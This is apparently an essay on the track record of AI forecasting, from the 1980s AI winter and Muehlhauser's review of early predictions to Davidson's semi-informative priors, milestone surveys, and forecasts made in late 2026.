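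Muehlhauser credits AI researchers with introducing the term at this panel, but McDermott was evidently repeating a phrase already in use. In another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains the term as an allusion to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

McDermott thought that even a milder version of the scenario was unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the audience that government funding, once started, tends to continue. DARPA abandoned the initiative's flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. By the end of the decade, Haigh writes, the winter McDermott had considered unlikely was taking place much as he had described.

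Another speaker, Roger Schank, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. By 1984 he hadn't, and he thought fifty years might not be enough. This supports the view that researchers learned from their early mistakes, although Schank was evidently still promising too much in 1974, a year after Muehlhauser's period of peak hype ends.

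Some people saw expert systems as more than narrow tools. McDermott and colleagues also record Schank's story of a property developer who believed that expert systems already contained everything a person knows. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained in 1983 that the ambitions of the Fifth Generation were nearly identical to the claims Simon and Newell had made in 1958. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the same period, aimed to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

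Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and his conclusion that the boom was "primarily" about narrow commercial systems seems right. On that reading, the overpromising argument rests on one period in which leading researchers wrongly predicted human-level AI, rather than the usual two.

### Who made the 65 forecasts

Muehlhauser also grouped the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' edited dataset by the social circles the forecasters belonged to. Five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where people discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

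He gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, which is almost certainly a slip for 19. The three named groups contain 46 forecasts, so another 29 would bring the total to 75, but the collection has 65. He also says that the three groups make up about 70% of the collection, which fits a total of 65, since 46 is 71% of that.

Kruel interviewed people as varied as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But he asked them all much the same questions within about two years, so their answers resemble a small survey more than 23 separate forecasts. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the futurists of the 1990s. MIRI's contractors had therefore found many of their forecasts in sources connected to MIRI. Muehlhauser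 suspects that people with contacts in machine learning, for example, would have found a rather different set.

This weakens any conclusion based on the pattern of dates in the collection, whether or not it favours the forecasters. For example, AI Impacts had found little difference between forecasts made before and after 2000, but people who read the same mailing lists and websites might well give similar answers in both periods, whatever was happening in AI.

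### What a careful observer would have believed

The overpromising argument holds only if people at the time could not tell a bad AI forecast from a good one. Muehlhauser tested this by reading the early critics and asking whether they would have convinced him.

The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who gave up on the book after four chapters, points out that Taube never explains why the theorem would prevent intelligence in machines but not in brains. Taube also held that translation requires intuition and, with little support, that computers cannot have it.

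Muehlhauser expected to dismiss Dreyfus as well, but after reading the 1965 report he judged its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Some histories portray Dreyfus as a badly informed philosopher whom AI researchers rightly ignored, and Muehlhauser had little hope for his critique of computing because he had written his dissertation on Heidegger. The few AI researchers who replied to Dreyfus had often misstated his arguments. Dreyfus made this easier by writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Muehlhauser did not have time to explain in detail why the report impressed him so much, so readers have to take his judgement largely on trust.

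Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop and was probably more eminent in the early 1960s than Simon or Minsky. On a 1961 panel he agreed that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He thought that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which components worked together in large groups and no single one had a simple function. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". But he expected remarkable advances in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years.

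John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel and began by saying he was not an expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was not at all convinced and answered McCarthy point by point. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

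Garvey describes an even earlier objection, from 1958, when the mathematician Richard Bellman called Simon and Newell's predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Bellman objected to making such promises in a scientific journal, which is different from calling them false, but he plainly didn't accept them uncritically.

Muehlhauser concluded that he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and spoken mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thought his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce if he had studied it for more than 40 hours for a serious assignment, such as advising a major funder, especially after Dreyfus's report appeared in 1965.

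The hours are guesses, and hindsight affects the whole exercise. Muehlhauser says he will never know what it is like to read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. At the time, he might have assumed the experts had seen a flaw he had missed, or never opened the report. People also respected long-range forecasting more in the 1960s, and psychologists had not yet published much of the evidence that experts are bad at it.

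Hindsight probably shaped Muehlhauser's reading list too. Dreyfus's report is easy to find now because it became famous, and it cites Shannon's remarks. An analyst in 1962 would have had no such guide, although the panel's proceedings came out that year and Shannon's name might have drawn attention to them. Still, Pierce, Shannon and Bellman were all wary of the most optimistic forecasts without the benefit of hindsight, which is better evidence than Muehlhauser's guess about himself. It suggests that a funder could have learned something by examining the technical claims instead of judging forecasts by the forecasters' reputations.

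### Why there is no correction factor

Muehlhauser described the investigation as incomplete and unsystematic, and wondered whether others reading the same material would form the same impressions. He concentrated on the earliest years, looked less closely at forecasts from the 1970s onwards, and did not ask the surviving pioneers what they remembered expecting. He had often found discrepancies between original documents and later accounts of them, and much of the MIRI dataset relied on the later accounts.

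The report does not give a number of years to add to a current forecast or a percentage by which to discount one. Muehlhauser probably could not have calculated either, because the dataset has only five forecasts from the scientists who worked in the years of peak hype, and most of their colleagues never published a date.

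## Conclusions for timelines and how forecasts fared, 2016 to 2026

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, took this history into account in his own forecast. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could qualify without matching people at everything. It would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some revolutionary technology, or cheaply do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

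Karnofsky answered the overpromising argument in a section on past "false alarms" that explicitly relied on Muehlhauser's report. He accepted that researchers had overestimated the speed of progress in at least one period, and thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed them. Muehlhauser, by contrast, guessed that enough study would have put him closer to the doubters. Karnofsky saw little sign of similar overestimation after the mid-1970s, and suggested that even the early forecasts may have been reasonable when people made them. He would discount researchers' claims somewhat because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history of AI forecasts gave little reason to discount them further.

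Muehlhauser's statement that researchers have been "fairly circumspect" since the 1970s is the weakest part of this account, because he had looked less closely at those decades. In the 1980s, few people published dates for human-level AI, but that doesn't show what others would have said if asked.

Karnofsky based the 10% mostly on other evidence. In the survey of AI researchers that he considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. He suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, so he put more weight on long discussions with three young researchers about which problems AI had yet to solve. The three were Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They could not identify a long list of separate obstacles that would clearly take decades to overcome. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were his friends and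 not a representative sample, and that readers could not check the conversations because they were undocumented. Relying on people so close to the work risks the selection bias that AI Impacts had warned about.

### What decades of failure imply

Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how well long-range forecasts of any kind turn out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had checked forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to be judged. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. Others were clear, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

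Vagueness was one of seven obstacles. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. Most of the exercises also had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Muehlhauser therefore could not fill a gap in the overpromising argument. AI forecasters have a poor record, but nobody knows whether it is worse than that of people forecasting other technologies over similar periods.

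Tom Davidson (2021), also writing for Open Philanthropy, used no forecasters' predictions in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI. (He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.) He then asked what chance this person should give AGI in 2021.

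He started with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed on every one of n attempts, and you knew nothing about it beforehand, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, that is 1/66. But the rule also implies that people in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Davidson thought this far too high, because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance, p. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is:

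1/(n + 1/p)

With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is the product of the chances of failure in each of the 16 years from 2021: 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 363/379, or about 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

The table compares this with the chance for the first 16 years of research, before any failures. Davidson reports the 20%, 9% and 4% in the last column, and the other figures follow from the formula.

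| Chance of success in the first year (p) | Chance within 16 years, no failures yet | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/26 | 39% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The second row describes someone who in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 25 years, a mild version of what Simon and Minsky were saying. That person should have become much less hopeful by 2021. Someone who started at 1/300 expected AGI to take centuries, so 64 years without it hardly change the forecast.

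The forecast then depends almost entirely on p. Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, based on comparisons between AGI and several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples of successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. He called all of these comparisons fairly weak, and thought someone could reasonably choose a value of p at least three times higher or lower than his. Using several reference classes reduces the problem of choosing one, but does not remove it.

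The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attempt is a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power, many more attempts fall in the near future, because both were growing quickly. This raises the 4% to 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. Davidson combined the versions, allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

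The model deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, which Davidson conceded is the most important evidence for some people. He thought this made its short-term figures too high in 2021, when the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but that reason for lowering them has since become much weaker. The calculation also addresses only half of the overpromising argument. It shows how much the absence of AGI so far should count against AGI arriving soon, but someone who expected AGI only because experts predicted it could still lose faith in those experts.

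### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts of smaller advances are easier to check. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers for AI Impacts. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine.

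He also calculated a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.21. Levermore found that they would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29). He took this as slight support for trusting the experts' other forecasts.

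The score is less impressive than it looks, however. Nine expected successes out of 32 is 28%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. The experts were right about the overall pace, but their opinions about particular tasks improved the score very little. They did have some idea which tasks would come sooner, since randomly swapping the dates between tasks worsened the score to 0.31. Levermore's method was also slightly unfair to them, because he rounded most of their probabilities down.

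Some of these forecasts were too early. The experts gave AI at least an even chance of beating the best human players at StarCraft and Angry Birds, and of folding laundry as well as people, by about the start of 2022. A year later, Levermore judged that it had done none of these. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players within six years. They were too pessimistic about other tasks, such as writing simple Python code and transcribing speech, which they had expected to take a decade. Shifting all AI forecasts later would have corrected some of these errors and made others worse.

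The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks in his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six of the experts' dates were too early and six too late, and he at first found their accuracy "mind-boggling". He became doubtful when he looked at a second survey, which Grace's team ran in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different respondents. Nine tasks came earlier than those respondents predicted, and none came later.

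AI could already do some of the nine tasks before the 2022 survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents did not expect AI to be good enough to win the tournament until 2027. They might have assumed that they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. That problem doesn't affect five of the other tasks, because ChatGPT was the first AI to do them, about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those tasks to take four to ten years.

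Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, and would choose much the same number whenever someone asked. Predictions for the median task partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022, its predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had given the same number of years both times. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer that year for several tasks.

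Forecasters with a strong track record did not do better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its summary of a 2025 report, compares their forecasts with what happened on 38 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions:

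| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
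| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. There were only four questions, and their outcomes are related because the same improvements in language models probably helped with all of them. But the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

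The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters with simple methods, a comparison Muehlhauser had found missing from older studies. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were, including those from AI. Accuracy on near-term questions is therefore of little use in deciding whose forecasts of more distant events to believe.

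### Dates for human-level AI

Far fewer forecasts of human-level AI have reached their target dates. The main ones to do so since 2016 are the 50-year answers in Michie's 1972 poll, which expired in 2022. Of the poll's 63 answers, 37 have now failed. The other 26 respondents chose "more than 50 years", the most common answer, which has not been refuted. Some of those who chose 50 years may not be wrong either, if they expected human-level AI in the early 2030s and picked the nearest option.

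Later surveys can't fail in this way yet, but their dates have moved. In October 2023, Grace's team repeated its survey with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports when respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

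The expected wait fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, whereas in the older forecasts that AI Impacts studied, it had stayed roughly the same for decades. The surveyed researchers therefore seem to have responded to events, probably including ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier surveys, but respondents from the added conferences gave similar answers, so the wider coverage doesn't explain the shift. Dates for the narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move.

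Respondents' answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date became 2116, which was 69 years later. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so, yet the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. A 13-year shift in the forecast looks less meaningful when a change in wording can move it by 69 years.

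Forecasts made with more elaborate methods also underwent large revisions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy analyst, estimated when someone would be able to afford to train an AI with as much computing power as the human brain. Her median for transformative AI was 2052, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040. Armstrong and Sotala had objected to this type of argument in 2012 because it assumes that AI needs no new insights. Cotra discussed that objection at length, and Alexander found her answer convincing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users cut about 20 years from their date for a fairly general AI after the language model GPT-3 appeared. They then added back about 15 years for no clear reason, and cut the estimate again in 2022.

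Alexander concluded in June 2023 that transformative AI would probably arrive in 10 to 40 years. He warned readers not to use the forecasts' poor quality as a reason to move the date in the direction they already preferred. This warning applies to the overpromising argument, because unreliable forecasts can also be too late, as they were for the recent milestones.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Some of the largest errors in the 2016 survey concerned mathematics. The median respondent expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. In 2023, respondents still expected AI to need more than ten years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in 2026.

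Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in the programming language Lean instead of as a conventional paper. Williams thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof with several independent programs, but mathematicians still have to work out and explain its new ideas. A person worked with the AI, so the proof does not strictly meet the 2016 milestone, which required AI to come up with theorems as well as prove them, but the forecast of 2066 now looks decades too late.

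According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), some people wonder whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. The proof alone is weak evidence for that. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check every step of a proof, and most human work can't be checked this way. Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics could still be right about human-level AI.

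The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the progress will spread. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A week before the Riemann proof, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to speed up research so much that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. As evidence that AI already accelerates its own development, he cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic.

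In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, a decade after Patel's date for expert-level AI, though automating all work is a harder test than matching experts.

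Paul Christiano, who sorted the forecasters into groups for AI Impacts in 2015, now has one of the shortest timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel summarizing Christiano's view as a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

These four people are no more representative than the futurists in the MIRI dataset, since podcasts tend to invite people with striking opinions about AI. But even Erdil, the most cautious of the four, gives a probability above 10% for the next two years or so, while Karnofsky used 10% as a minimum for the twenty years to 2036.

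Some of their predictions can be checked soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The experts in the 2016 survey had given AI an even chance of folding laundry by about 2022.
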